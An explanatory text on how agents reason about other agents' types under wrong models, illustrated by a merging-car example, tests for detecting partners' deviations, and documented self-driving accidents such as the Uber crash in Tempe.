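This solution depends heavily on the oracle. Foster and Young argued that a rational player tosses a coin only if both sides are exactly equally good, and that tiny random changes to the payoffs would almost always break the tie. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class doesn't allow such arbitrary changes, and that the oracle influences the players' beliefs enough to make the two sides exactly equal. All the players have to share the same oracle. A real computer can approximate the oracle ever more closely but cannot compute how close the approximation is. The result proves that learners can hold consistent beliefs about each other, but a robot could not use it as it stands.

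*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) also uses reflective oracles, but its agents predict their own actions as well as everyone else's. Each hypothesis describes a whole world with the agent in it, and simpler worlds have a higher prior. A world with two similar agents takes less information to describe than one with two different agents, so the agent initially expects others to resemble it. It can then treat its own choice as evidence about theirs, just as one teammate's role in the soccer example is evidence about the other's.

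An agent's beliefs about how similar others are to it affect what it does. Two identical copies playing the Prisoner's Dilemma will cooperate because each expects the other to make the same choice, even though betrayal is the best choice in standard game theory. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents approach a state in which each responds optimally to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about similarity, which may be wrong. An agent that mistakes a stranger for a copy of itself could therefore cooperate and be betrayed.

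### The closest wrong type

If the true type is not on the list, the product formula will in the long run favour the type with the smallest *Kullback–Leibler divergence* from the truth. This is a measure of how badly a type predicts:

divergence = sum over all actions of: true probability × ln(true probability / type's probability)

The divergence is zero if the type's probabilities are right, and it grows as they get worse. It is large when the type treats something fairly common as nearly impossible. The basic theorem comes from Berk (1966), *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved a version for infinitely many possibilities, with conditions that determine how quickly the belief concentrates.

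The merging car's real driver, who yields 85% of the time, has a divergence of 0.18 from "courteous" and 0.65 from "assertive". Suppose the car starts with even odds and watches this driver meet 20 merging cars, yielding to 17 of them. Each yield multiplies the odds for "courteous" by 0.98/0.30, or about 3.27. Each refusal multiplies them by 0.02/0.70, which is the same as dividing by 35. The final odds are

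(0.98/0.30)¹⁷ × (0.02/0.70)³ ≈ 12,800 to 1.

The car is now more than 99.99% sure that the driver is courteous, although neither type is right. The divergences differ by 0.473, and *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) shows that each observation multiplies the odds by roughly *e* to the power of that difference. Over 20 observations, this again comes to a factor of about 12,800.

A cautious prior doesn't help for long. If the car had started with only 4% on "courteous", the odds would still be over 500 to 1 in favour of that type. More data would strengthen the car's mistaken belief. After 200 merges with the same share of yields, the odds would be about 10⁴¹ to 1, and the car would still expect the driver to yield 98% of the time. A courteous driver would have less than a 1% chance of refusing three or more times in 20 merges, but the car needs a separate test to detect that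 the refusals are so unlikely for that type.

One refusal cancels out almost exactly three yields, so in the long run the car will class as courteous any driver who yields more than 75% of the time. But merging is worth the risk only with drivers who yield more than 95.2% of the time. The car will therefore class every driver between those two figures as courteous even though merging with them is too risky.

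If a driver yields almost exactly 75% of the time, the two types are equally close to the truth, and the car's belief never settles. Its odds drift at random, and after 100 observations they can easily be hundreds of millions to one in either direction. Given enough time, the car will go from near-certainty that the driver is courteous to near-certainty that the driver is assertive, and back again. Berk gave an example of this kind of failure.

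So far the car has only watched, but an agent that acts also affects what it sees, and this can change which wrong type is closest to the truth. Esponda and Pouzo define a *Berk-Nash equilibrium* as a state in which each player's strategy is a best response to its beliefs, and those beliefs include only the listed possibilities that come closest to the truth, given what the players' strategies lead them to observe. They prove that if the players' behaviour settles down, it settles into such an equilibrium.

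In one of their examples, an instructor watches a student perform twice and praises or criticises the first performance. The performances are independent random draws, so feedback has no effect. But the instructor only considers models in which the second performance equals the first plus some effect of the feedback. Because extremes rarely repeat, poor performances tend to be followed by better ones, and good performances by worse ones. An instructor who criticises below-average work and praises the rest will therefore conclude that criticism raises the next result by about 0.8 standard deviations and that praise lowers it by the same amount. Criticising some good work then seems worthwhile too, so in equilibrium the instructor is too harsh, even though everything they observe seems to justify it.

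In another example, a seller can charge 2 or 10, and the true demand curve is not among those the seller considers. Charging 2 earns 68 on average, but the curve that best fits those sales predicts that charging 10 would earn 100. When the seller charges 10, it earns only 20, and the curves that best fit those sales predict that charging 2 would earn more. The only equilibrium is to charge 2 with probability 35/36 and 10 with probability 1/36, even though 2 is always better.

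A wrong model can also be harmless. Esponda and Pouzo describe a worker who pays a higher tax rate on each extra slice of income but believes that the rate on extra income is constant. If the worker can estimate that rate separately from the average rate, the estimate will be right on average at the worker's current income, and the worker will put in the right amount of effort. A worker who assumes that the two rates are the same will work too much. The first worker's mistake about the tax system is harmless because the choice of effort depends only on the rate on extra income at the worker's current income. The merging car's decision depends on the driver's chance of yielding, which the car gets wrong.

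## How a wrong belief leads to a harmful plan

The merging car's mistaken belief does the car no harm until it acts on that belief. How a belief becomes an action depends on the planning method. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy gave a general planning method for type-based agents, *Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination* (HBA).

### From belief to action

The name joins two ideas. Harsanyi's players average over the types they might face. Richard Bellman, a mathematician who studied decisions made in stages, valued an action by its immediate payoff plus the value of the best continuation. HBA does both. For each action it could take, the agent computes

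score = sum over types of: belief in the type × sum over the partner's possible actions of: probability that this type takes that action × (payoff now + *γ* × best score from the next situation)

The discount factor *γ* is between 0 and 1, and lower values make later payoffs count for less. The agent calculates the "best score from the next situation" by applying the same formula one step later, so the calculation branches into a tree of possible futures. If chance also affects what happens next, the agent averages over those outcomes too. It then takes the action with the highest score, choosing at random if several tie.

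Suppose the merging car is 90% sure that the driver is courteous. Merging now scores

0.9 × 0.58 + 0.1 × (−13.70) ≈ −0.85,

so the car waits. A simpler method is to pick the likeliest type and plan as if it were certain. That car would count on +0.58 and merge, although by its own beliefs it should expect to lose. In fact it would merge whenever it thought "courteous" even slightly more likely than "assertive", while a car using HBA needs to be about 96% sure.

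Because the HBA car looks ahead, it also considers a third option, watching the driver meet one other merging car before deciding. If the driver yields, which the car expects with probability 0.912, its belief that the driver is courteous rises to 96.7% and merging becomes worth about 0.11. If the driver refuses, that belief drops to 20% and the car stays where it is. Watching first is therefore worth 0.912 × 0.11, or about 0.10, which is more than merging now or never merging.

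This works only if the agent allows for how its beliefs will change. In Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's original formula, the agent planned ahead without updating its beliefs, so it would have seen no value in watching. Albrecht and colleagues later had the agent update its beliefs in every future it imagined. They point out that it then needs no separate rule for when to gather information, though this reasoning assumes the true type is on the agent's list.

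The driver who yields 85% of the time is not on the list. With this driver, the car that watches first will see a yield 85% of the time and then merge, losing an average of 2.15 per merge. Watching first is therefore worth −1.83 rather than +0.10.

Averaging over types, as HBA does, protects an agent whose beliefs reflect its uncertainty, but it stops helping once the evidence has made the car confident in the wrong type. After 20 observed merges in which this driver yielded 17 times, the car assigned more than 99.99% probability to "courteous". Both planning methods then calculate an expected value of +0.58 for merging, when the true average is −2.15 and waiting gives 0.

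### Harmless and critical type lists

A wrong list of types does not always cause harm. In a foraging game, Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's agent had just a few types, supplied by its designers, yet it completed tasks more efficiently and with a wider range of partners than three algorithms that learned as they went.

Albrecht and colleagues give a small example of both outcomes. A partner alternates between left and right, starting with left, and the agent completes its task as soon as it makes the same choice as the partner. The agent considers two types for the partner, one that always goes right and one that repeats left, right, right. Each type predicts the partner's choice correctly only about half the time. But both correctly predict "right" for the second round, so the agent finishes by then whichever type it believes the partner to be.

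Now suppose that the only type on the list alternates the other way, starting with right. The agent goes right and the partner goes left, then the agent goes left and the partner goes right, and so on forever. If the type allows a 1% chance of the other move, a surprise never reduces the type's weight to zero. The agent still gives it 100% of its belief because it has no alternative, and before every round it expects to succeed with probability 0.99.

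Albrecht and colleagues call such a list *critical*. More exactly, a list is critical if the agent may enter a set of unfinished situations and never leave it, even though in each situation some action has a chance of leading to completion, both in fact and by the agent's own estimate. The agent keeps choosing actions it thinks will work, but it needs different ones.

One remedy is to include a model that learns the partner's behaviour from scratch. As this model becomes more accurate, the agent's belief shifts to it. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy proposed a version in which the designer supplies the concepts behind a behaviour and the agent learns the rest from what it sees, so the agent can generalise to situations it has not met.

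Even a crude learner helps the merging car. Suppose the car also considers a third type, equally likely at first, that yields with probability (yields so far + 1) / (merges so far + 2). After 17 yields in 20 merges, the car assigns this type a probability of about 88% and "courteous" 12%. It now expects the driver to yield about 84% of the time, which is nearly right, so it waits. However, the car must see five yields in a row before it starts merging, instead of the three it needed with two equally likely types.

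How good does a list have to be? Albrecht and colleagues answer by comparing two HBA agents on the same task. One always knows its partners' true types, and the other has only its list and its beliefs. The sole payoff is 1 for completing the task. They prove a series of guarantees, the first three of which require a list that isn't critical:

| Guarantee | What the agent with the list must do |
|---|---|
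| If the informed agent has some chance of completing the task, so does the other | Take only actions that really have a chance of leading to completion |
| If the informed agent is certain to complete it, so is the other | Enter only situations that the informed agent might also enter |
| Both have the same chance of completing it, if later payoffs count in full | Take only actions that the informed agent might also take |

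The strongest guarantee is that both agents have the same chance of finishing within any given number of steps. It holds if there is a *probabilistic bisimulation* between them, which is a way to sort all situations into groups so that both agents start in the same group, no group mixes finished and unfinished situations, and whenever the two agents are in the same group, they have the same probability of moving to each group next. The agents may still take different actions and pass through different situations, so the types on the list can be wrong in any respect that doesn't change how the task progresses.

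Designers can check this condition with existing model-checking software, but this requires the true types, so they can test a list of types only against partners they have already modelled. The analysis also scores every failure 0, whether a car crashes or waits forever, so the guarantees are not very informative about a task like merging, where a crash is much worse than a wait.

### Beliefs that never meet contrary evidence

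In the example with left and right, the agent sees its prediction fail every round. Other wrong beliefs last because the agent's own plan keeps it from seeing evidence against them.

Suppose the merging car meets the same courteous driver every day, learns only from its own merges and considers only that day's score. If it starts with even odds that the driver is courteous, merging has an expected score of −6.56, so it waits. It learns nothing from waiting, so it waits again the next day. It will give up 0.58 a day for as long as the two keep meeting, and nothing it observes will conflict with its beliefs.

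Starting with more trust doesn't fully solve this. A car that is 97% sure that the other driver is courteous will merge on the first day. But a courteous driver refuses 2% of the time, and a refusal on the first day would cut the car's belief to 48%. The car would then stop merging and keep that belief permanently. A refusal on any of the first three days would have this effect, and a courteous driver has about a 6% chance of refusing at least once in that time.

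Game theorists call the general pattern a *self-confirming equilibrium*, a term from Fudenberg and Levine. Each player's strategy is a best response to their beliefs. Those beliefs are right about everything that actually happens, but they may be wrong about what would happen if the player did something else. Albrecht and colleagues cite a result by Dekel and colleagues that players who learn without a common prior can end up in a self-confirming equilibrium that is not a Nash equilibrium, so at least one of them could gain by switching strategies.

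A household robot might wrongly believe that its human partner can't lift boxes. As long as the robot does all the carrying, nothing it sees will contradict that belief.

An untested belief is a problem when it is the only reason a plan looks good. If the plan would be best anyway, the belief is harmless. For example, an agent that always cooperates doesn't need to know how harshly its partner would punish betrayal if betrayal would be a mistake regardless.

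An agent that plans far enough ahead may decide to run a test, since it can benefit many times from what it learns. If it can look only a few steps ahead, Albrecht and colleagues suggest that adding a rule that makes it explore on purpose may be worthwhile. Testing is easy for the household robot, which only has to leave a box where it is for a minute, but the merging car has a 70% chance of losing 20 points each time it tests an assertive driver.

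Mistaken distrust therefore tends to last longer than mistaken trust, because an agent that withdraws from its partner stops collecting evidence that could correct its belief. A trusting agent keeps dealing with its partner and so keeps collecting that evidence, although a poor list can prevent it from using the evidence, as with the 85% driver.

### Excessive distrust

Two agents can become hostile to each other even if neither began with a hostile aim. Suppose two cooperators play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and each accidentally makes the wrong move 5% of the time. Each treats any betrayal by the other as proof of hostility, and always betrays from then on.

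The probability that neither agent makes a mistake in a given round is 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, so the probability of at least one mistake is 0.0975. On average, the first mistake comes in round 1/0.0975, or about 10.3. Half of such pairs have stopped cooperating by the end of round 7, and fewer than 1 in 100 are still cooperating after 50 rounds.

The mistakes themselves lower the players' scores only slightly. With the payoffs used earlier (4 for betraying a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 2 for mutual betrayal and 1 for being betrayed), two players who ignored each other's slips would average 2.95 per round, 0.05 less than perfect cooperators, and would each score about 295 over 100 rounds. The unforgiving pair score about 210 each, and nearly all of the difference comes from how they interpret the first slip.

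The error comes from the list of types the agent considers, not from Bayes' rule. If the cooperator on that list never errs, one betrayal reduces its probability to zero, no matter how many cooperative moves came before. Suppose instead that the list has a cooperator who errs 5% of the time and a hostile type who betrays 95% of the time. Each betrayal then multiplies the odds of hostility by 19, and each cooperative move divides them by 19. Starting from even odds, ten cooperative moves and one betrayal leave the odds at 19⁹ to 1 in favour of the cooperator.

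A simpler fix is to wait for two betrayals in a row before retaliating. Cooperation then lasts about 210 rounds on average instead of ten. Against a partner who always betrays, the agent loses only one point by waiting, because it gets a payoff of 1 instead of 2 for one more round. A partner who knows the rule can do more damage by betraying every second round, which never triggers retaliation.

### Accidents on the road

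The best-documented cases of wrong predictions leading to harm involve self-driving cars, but wrong predictions don't cause every self-driving accident. The software works in three stages, and a failure in any of them can cause a crash. *Perception* detects and classifies nearby objects, *prediction* estimates where they will go, and *planning* chooses the car's path.

Companies that recall driving software in the United States describe the defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox has filed several such reports. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) describes a perception defect that could cause a stopped vehicle to lose track of a person lying right beside it and drive off. Perception also seems to be the main problem in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), where a robotaxi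 drove into a fire scene hidden by heavy smoke. The defect in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) looks more like a planning error, because vehicles crossed lane lines unnecessarily near intersections and sometimes stopped in front of oncoming traffic.

In February 2016, a prediction error led one of Google's self-driving test cars to collide with a bus in Mountain View, California, in a situation very close to the merging example. The car had pulled over to the right-hand side of a wide lane to make a turn and found sandbags in the way. It let some traffic pass, then edged back towards the middle of the lane at about 2 mph and touched the side of a bus travelling at 15 mph. The project's head, Chris Urmson, said in an interview quoted in DW's *Google self-driving car 'collided' with bus* that the car had seen and tracked the bus. According to Waymo's *Scenes from the streets* (2016),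 the car predicted that the bus would yield because the car was ahead of it.

The car's test driver made the same mistake. According to Google's accident report, quoted in *Watch Google's Self-Driving Car Hit a Bus* (Crowe, 2016), the driver saw the bus approaching about three seconds before contact and believed it would stop or slow down. Google supposed that the bus driver expected the car to stay put. It then changed the software to treat buses and other large vehicles as less likely to yield than other traffic. This in effect split one type of driver into two, which should help with buses but not with drivers who fit neither type.

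On 8 April 2025, a Zoox robotaxi in Las Vegas misjudged a car that was creeping out of a driveway at right angles to the road. Claims Journal (2025) reported that the robotaxi expected the car to keep going, so it slowed down and steered right. The car stopped to let it pass, and the two collided. Nobody was hurt. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), Zoox said the robotaxi could base its path on an "inaccurately confident prediction", leaving it too little time to respond. Zoox found that this could happen only above 40 mph, and it updated the software in all 270 affected vehicles within nine days of the crash.

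This time the software misclassified a courteous driver as assertive. In the merging example, the loss from that error is only 0.58 because the car responds by waiting. The robotaxi swerved, which is safe only if the other car goes where the software predicts. Assuming that other drivers are assertive protects a car only if its plan also works when they are courteous.

Braking can also cause harm. NHTSA found that hard braking by Zoox vehicles had contributed to four collisions with vulnerable road users, such as motorcyclists, three of which caused injuries. Zoox conceded in a recall that its software may have "reacted over-cautiously". In one case that Zoox described to NHTSA, a test vehicle in Las Vegas braked needlessly hard for a cyclist alongside it, and a motorcycle that was apparently speeding up to overtake hit it from behind. The merging example gives waiting a score of 0, but a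 sudden stop on a busy road can deserve a negative score when nobody behind expects it.

Some road users are so unusual that designers could hardly have listed them. On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car wrongly predicted the pickup's motion and hit it. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions were minor and injured nobody. Waymo described them in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), which covered 444 vehicles. Waymo added that the tow truck was improperly driving straight in a turning lane, and that such an arrangement of vehicles is exceptionally rare.

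The second collision is more instructive because two cars with the same software are likely to make the same error in the same unusual situation, whereas two human drivers might well have judged the pickup differently. Neither car's accident could improve how the other drove until Waymo updated the software, which it began doing nine days later.

Sometimes the public record isn't detailed enough to show which part of a system failed. In August 2026 the company Avride recalled the software in 223 vehicles. According to the defect summary in *Ads software may cause unexpected vehicle movement* (2026), the software could direct a car to change lanes or merge without yielding or keeping a safe distance. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) traces the recall to an inquiry that the regulator opened in May, after 21 reported incidents. A car could behave this way because it wrongly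 expected other vehicles to make room, because it failed to detect them, or because it predicted their movements correctly but planned badly.

### The Tempe crash

The most serious and best-documented case involves all three stages. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

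Uber's software assigned most objects a goal based on their class, such as following the lane for a vehicle in a traffic lane. It combined this goal with the object's past movement to predict a path, so a class worked much like a type. It gave objects in the class "other" no goal and treated them as standing still. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk, but only from a continuous record of movement under the label "pedestrian", which it never gave the woman.

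| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between standing still and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
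| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the software changed her classification, it discarded the record of where she had been. So although it detected her early and tracked her until the crash, it never recognized that she was steadily walking across the road. The product formula for updating beliefs can fail for the opposite reason, because it never discards old evidence.

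A correct prediction 2.5 seconds before impact could have given the car time to stop. It was still about 48 metres from the pedestrian, and within the braking limits Uber had set, it needed roughly 42 metres to stop from 44.6 mph. But the car had no plan to avoid her until 1.5 seconds before impact. That plan was to steer past her on the right, the side she was walking towards, and by 1.2 seconds before impact it was no longer possible.

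Planning rules then used up most of the remaining time. To avoid braking hard for false alarms, Uber had designed the software to wait one second before responding to an emergency, while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. If the car could no longer avoid a crash, the software also didn't allow it to brake at full strength just to reduce the impact. With 0.2 seconds left, the software sounded an alert and began a plan to slow the car gradually. The car hit her at 39 mph.

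The NTSB named the operator, rather than the wrong prediction, as the probable cause. The operator was there to catch such failures but had spent about a third of the drive looking down towards a mobile phone, including five of the last six seconds. The NTSB also criticised Uber's poor safety culture, which had led to inadequate risk assessment and weak supervision of operators. It further criticised Arizona's lax oversight of testing and the pedestrian's decision to cross there, possibly under the influence of drugs.

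Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming the sensors worked perfectly. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's system available during automated driving, let its own software brake hard to soften a collision, and stopped that software from discarding an object's history when it reclassified the object.

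## Testing whether any listed type fits

After a driver of an unlisted type yields in 17 of 20 merges, the merging car assigns a probability of more than 99.99% to the driver being courteous. But as Albrecht and colleagues point out, a posterior only measures how likely the listed types are relative to each other, so both of the car's types may fit the driver badly.

The weights before rescaling also don't show whether any listed type fits, because any particular long sequence is improbable. The courteous type gives this exact sequence of yields and refusals a probability of about 6 in a million, but even a type with the correct figure of 85% would give it only about 2 in 10,000. The car has to compare the result with what courteous drivers normally do.

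A test at the 1% level rejects a type if that type would produce a result at least as extreme as the one observed less than 1% of the time. A courteous driver refuses 2% of the time, so the chance of three or more refusals in 20 merges is about 0.7%. The test therefore rejects "courteous", even though the odds favour it over "assertive" by about 12,800 to 1. It also rejects "assertive", since an assertive driver would yield 17 or more times in 20 less than once in a million tries. Because the test rejects both types, the car can conclude that its list is wrong.

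The test needs enough data to be useful. Three refusals in 20 is exactly what one would expect from a driver who yields 85% of the time, but such a driver will often refuse only once or twice:

| Merges watched | Refusals needed to reject "courteous" | Chance of rejecting it for a courteous driver | Chance of rejecting it for the 85% driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 0.1% | 18% |
| 20 | 3 | 0.7% | 60% |
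| 50 | 5 | 0.3% | 89% |
| 100 | 7 | 0.4% | Over 99% |

Smaller differences take longer to find. A driver who yields 94% of the time is also too risky to merge with, but 20 merges would be enough to detect this driver only about 12% of the time. Failing to detect this driver does less harm, though, because merging loses 0.26 on average instead of 2.15.

Rejecting a type also doesn't prove that the plan based on it is bad. If a driver yields 230 times in a row, a test for too few refusals will reject "courteous", since a courteous driver would do this less than 1% of the time, but merging is still the right choice.

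An agent that spreads its belief over several types can test the mixture instead of each type. Albrecht and colleagues show that any set of beliefs and types is equivalent to one combined type, whose probability of taking each action is the average of the individual types' probabilities, weighted by belief. For the partner who tosses a coin between types A and B, an even mixture of the two passes the test even though each type alone fails.

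### The behavioural hypothesis test

Counting refusals works because a courteous driver has the same 2% chance of refusing every time. Most types react to what has happened so far, so the probabilities they predict change from round to round. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?*, designed a test for such cases. It needs only the partner's actions and the probabilities that the hypothesis gave for each round, and it works as follows:

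1. In each round, the agent draws a simulated action from the hypothesis, given the real history up to that point. This builds up a simulated sequence as long as the real one.
2. A score function rates how well each sequence matches the predicted probabilities. The agent subtracts the simulated score from the real score at every stage of the interaction and averages these differences.
3. The agent draws further simulated sequences, typically 50, and compares each of them with the first simulated one in the same way. This shows how large the difference tends to be when the hypothesis is right.
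4. It fits a curve to those differences and works out a *p-value*, which is low if the real difference would be unusual under the hypothesis. If the p-value is below 1%, the agent rejects the hypothesis.

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy illustrate the problem with five rounds in which a partner chooses among three actions. One of their score functions divides the predicted probability of the chosen action by that of the likeliest action. Applied to their example, it gives these scores:

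| Round | Predicted probabilities of actions 1, 2 and 3 | Action taken | Score | Average score if the hypothesis is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 | 2 | 0.17 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 | 3 | 0.29 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 0.0, 0.4, 0.6 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The partner never took an action that the hypothesis ruled out, so the agent can't dismiss the hypothesis outright. But the scores average 0.47, well below the 0.81 expected if the hypothesis were correct. Listing every possible sequence shows that the scores under a correct hypothesis would average 0.47 or less only about 0.3% of the time. With more rounds and actions, there are too many sequences to list, so the agent simulates a sample.

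The differences are often lopsided early on, so the fitted curve is a *skew-normal* distribution, a bell curve that can lean to one side. To save computation, Albrecht and Ramamoorthy define the p-value as the curve's height at the observed difference divided by its height at the peak. A p-value of 1% under this definition is stronger evidence against a hypothesis than it sounds. On an ordinary bell curve, the height falls to 1% of the peak about three standard deviations from the centre, and a correct hypothesis would produce a difference at least that far out only about 0.24% of the time.

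### Why one score is not enough

An ideal score function would, on average, give its highest score only to the true hypothesis. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy doubt that one exists for every kind of behaviour. It is much easier to find functions that always give the true hypothesis the highest score but give some wrong ones the same score. With several such functions, a wrong hypothesis goes undetected only if it ties with the true one on all of them.

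The test uses three scores. The first is the ratio in the table. The second measures how close the chosen action's predicted probability is to that of an action drawn from the hypothesis. The third compares how often the partner took each action overall with how often the hypothesis predicted it. The test averages the differences on the three scores with equal weight, so differences in opposite directions on different scores can cancel out.

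Some wrong hypotheses do as well as the correct one on all three scores. Suppose the hypothesis is that the partner chooses between A and B by tossing a fair coin each round, but it actually alternates between them. Both actions always have a predicted probability of 0.5, so the first two scores are perfect. The partner takes each action half the time, so the third looks fine too. A score that counted how often the partner repeats its last action would soon reveal the pattern. Designers therefore have to guess how their hypotheses might be wrong, much as they had to guess the types.

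### What the experiments found

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy first tried partners that ignored the agent's actions. Each partner chose among 2, 10 or 20 actions, with new random probabilities every round. They simulated 1,000 interactions of 10,000 steps each, and gave the agent the correct hypothesis in half of them and a wrong one in the rest. Accuracy was the share of steps at which the agent rejected a wrong hypothesis or kept a correct one.

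Accuracy was often close to 100%, even with 20 actions. The main exception was the third score used alone, which rarely exposed wrong hypotheses because random probabilities average out over thousands of rounds, so all these partners take each action about equally often. Adding either of the other scores solved this problem, although the second and third together needed much more evidence when there were many actions. Fifty simulated sequences were enough, and even ten gave an average accuracy of about 90%. Each step took less than 10 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, so the test is fast enough to run during an interaction.

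The results were worse with partners that reacted to the agent. These partners came from the same three generators as in the experiment on priors, including the decision trees and neural networks. For each generator, Albrecht and Ramamoorthy simulated ten interactions in each of the 78 two-player games. The agent generally kept correct hypotheses but often failed to reject wrong ones, whichever scores it used.

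The agent's own behaviour caused this. A decision tree chooses its move based on the agent's last three moves, which can form eight sequences. An agent that always cooperates sees the tree's response to only one of them. If the hypothesis is right about that response and wrong about the other seven, every prediction comes true, and no score function can detect the error. Passing the test therefore shows only that the hypothesis fits the situations that have come up.

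### Probing and its price

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy repeated the experiment with an agent that chose its moves at random, so each of the eight sequences came up in about one round in eight. Accuracy improved greatly for the trees, which never randomise, so one unexpected response is enough to refute a hypothesis. It remained fairly low for the neural networks, which choose randomly, so one surprising move is only weak evidence against a hypothesis. Two different networks can also give almost the same probabilities, but missing a difference that small usually does little harm.

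Random moves are a poor way to expose behaviour that depends on a long sequence of moves. If a partner changes its behaviour only after being betrayed ten times in a row, an agent that decides each move by coin toss will take about 2,000 rounds on average to trigger the change. Other methods choose their test moves deliberately, but Albrecht and Ramamoorthy note that these methods require heavy computation and restrict the hypotheses to simple forms.

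The experiment also did not account for the harm probing can do. In a real Prisoner's Dilemma, betraying a trigger agent once to test its type ends cooperation for good, so the probing agent learns its partner's type too late to keep cooperating with it.

A partner may also be testing the agent. Suppose an agent and its partner have agreed to cooperate, and each tolerates accidental betrayals in 5% of rounds. If the agent adds deliberate probes and betrays in 10% of rounds, each round gives its partner only weak evidence of the probing. A partner who suspects exactly this would need about 220 rounds on average to gather evidence favoring that suspicion by 100 to 1. By then the agent would have betrayed about 22 times, about half of them on purpose. Rarer probes attract less suspicion but teach the agent less per round.

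### Repeated checks and false alarms

An agent that tests its hypothesis after every action has many chances to reject it by mistake. If the merging car applies its 1% test after each merge, it has about a 2.5% chance of rejecting a courteous driver within 65 merges, and the risk keeps growing. If it kept testing forever, it would eventually reject every courteous driver.

Brief false rejections barely lower Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's measure of accuracy, because each affects only a few steps in 10,000. They matter far more to an agent that gives up on its partner at the first rejection.

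Newer tests keep the overall risk fixed however often the agent checks. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems*, describe their method as betting against the hypothesis. The agent starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and updates it after every action:

new stake = old stake × (action's probability under an alternative / action's probability under the hypothesis)

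If the hypothesis is right, these bets are fair, so the stake stays at 1 on average. The chance that it ever reaches 100 is then at most 1%, however often the agent checks. The agent can therefore reject the hypothesis as soon as the stake reaches 100. If it monitors ten partners, it can keep the overall risk of wrongly rejecting a hypothesis within 1% by waiting for a stake of 1,000.

The agent doesn't need to know the alternative in advance. *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) builds it from the partner's past actions. For the merging car, the alternative can be the crude learner used earlier as a third type. After 17 yields in 20 merges, the stake is about 7, so the car can't yet reject "courteous". After 34 yields in 40, the stake is about 197, and the car rejects it. Being able to check at any time roughly doubles the evidence needed in this example.

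Gauthier and colleagues tested the method in a small soccer game on a grid. An attacker was supposed to follow a computed strategy but sometimes switched to a timid one. The time to detection grew with the inverse square of the deviation, so an attacker that deviated half as often took about four times as long to detect. The same pattern held in a predator-prey game, where the monitor wasn't given the size of the deviation.

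The theory also explains why reactive partners are hard to test. Evidence builds up at a rate equal to the divergence between the two strategies, averaged over the situations that occur. If the strategies differ only in situations that never occur, that average is zero and no evidence builds up.

### When a false alarm ends cooperation

Capitaine and colleagues use their test to enforce agreements. Players agree on a partly random strategy, so a single action seldom proves that anyone has broken the agreement. They cooperate until the test rejects, then punish forever. The test caps the chance that two honest players ever punish each other, and it allows deviations too small to gain much.

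The guarantee of catching cheats in finite time covers only players who deviate in the same way from the start. A player who first builds up a good record can take longer to catch. Suppose a driver yields in 98 of the first 100 merges, then in only 85% of later ones. After the first 100 merges, the car's stake has fallen to about 0.04. It then takes roughly 70 more merges to grow to 100, about twice as many as if the driver had yielded 85% of the time from the start.

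Their second test divides the game into blocks of fixed length and judges each block separately, so good behavior in earlier blocks doesn't offset later deviations. It works against any pattern of deviation, though a player can still put the most profitable moves at the start of a block. But the test no longer limits the overall risk of a false alarm. If the risk is 1% per block, honest players have about a 50% chance of starting permanent punishment within 69 blocks. Players who expect a long relationship could reduce this damage by making the punishment temporary, but the proofs assume it is permanent.

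### After a rejection

An agent that rejects its hypothesis still needs a plan, and some theorists have players try another hypothesis. *Regret testing* (2006) describes a rule in which a player whose hypothesis has become too improbable draws a new one at random from everything the opponent could be doing. Foster and Young, in *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium*, analyse players who keep testing and replacing their hypotheses in this way. Yang and Wu (2025), in *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games*, let players also change their beliefs spontaneously, but less often when they are doing well, and prove that play converges to a set of approximate Nash equilibria. These results concern long-run play, and a self-driving car that tried out random beliefs about other drivers would crash long before reaching that point.

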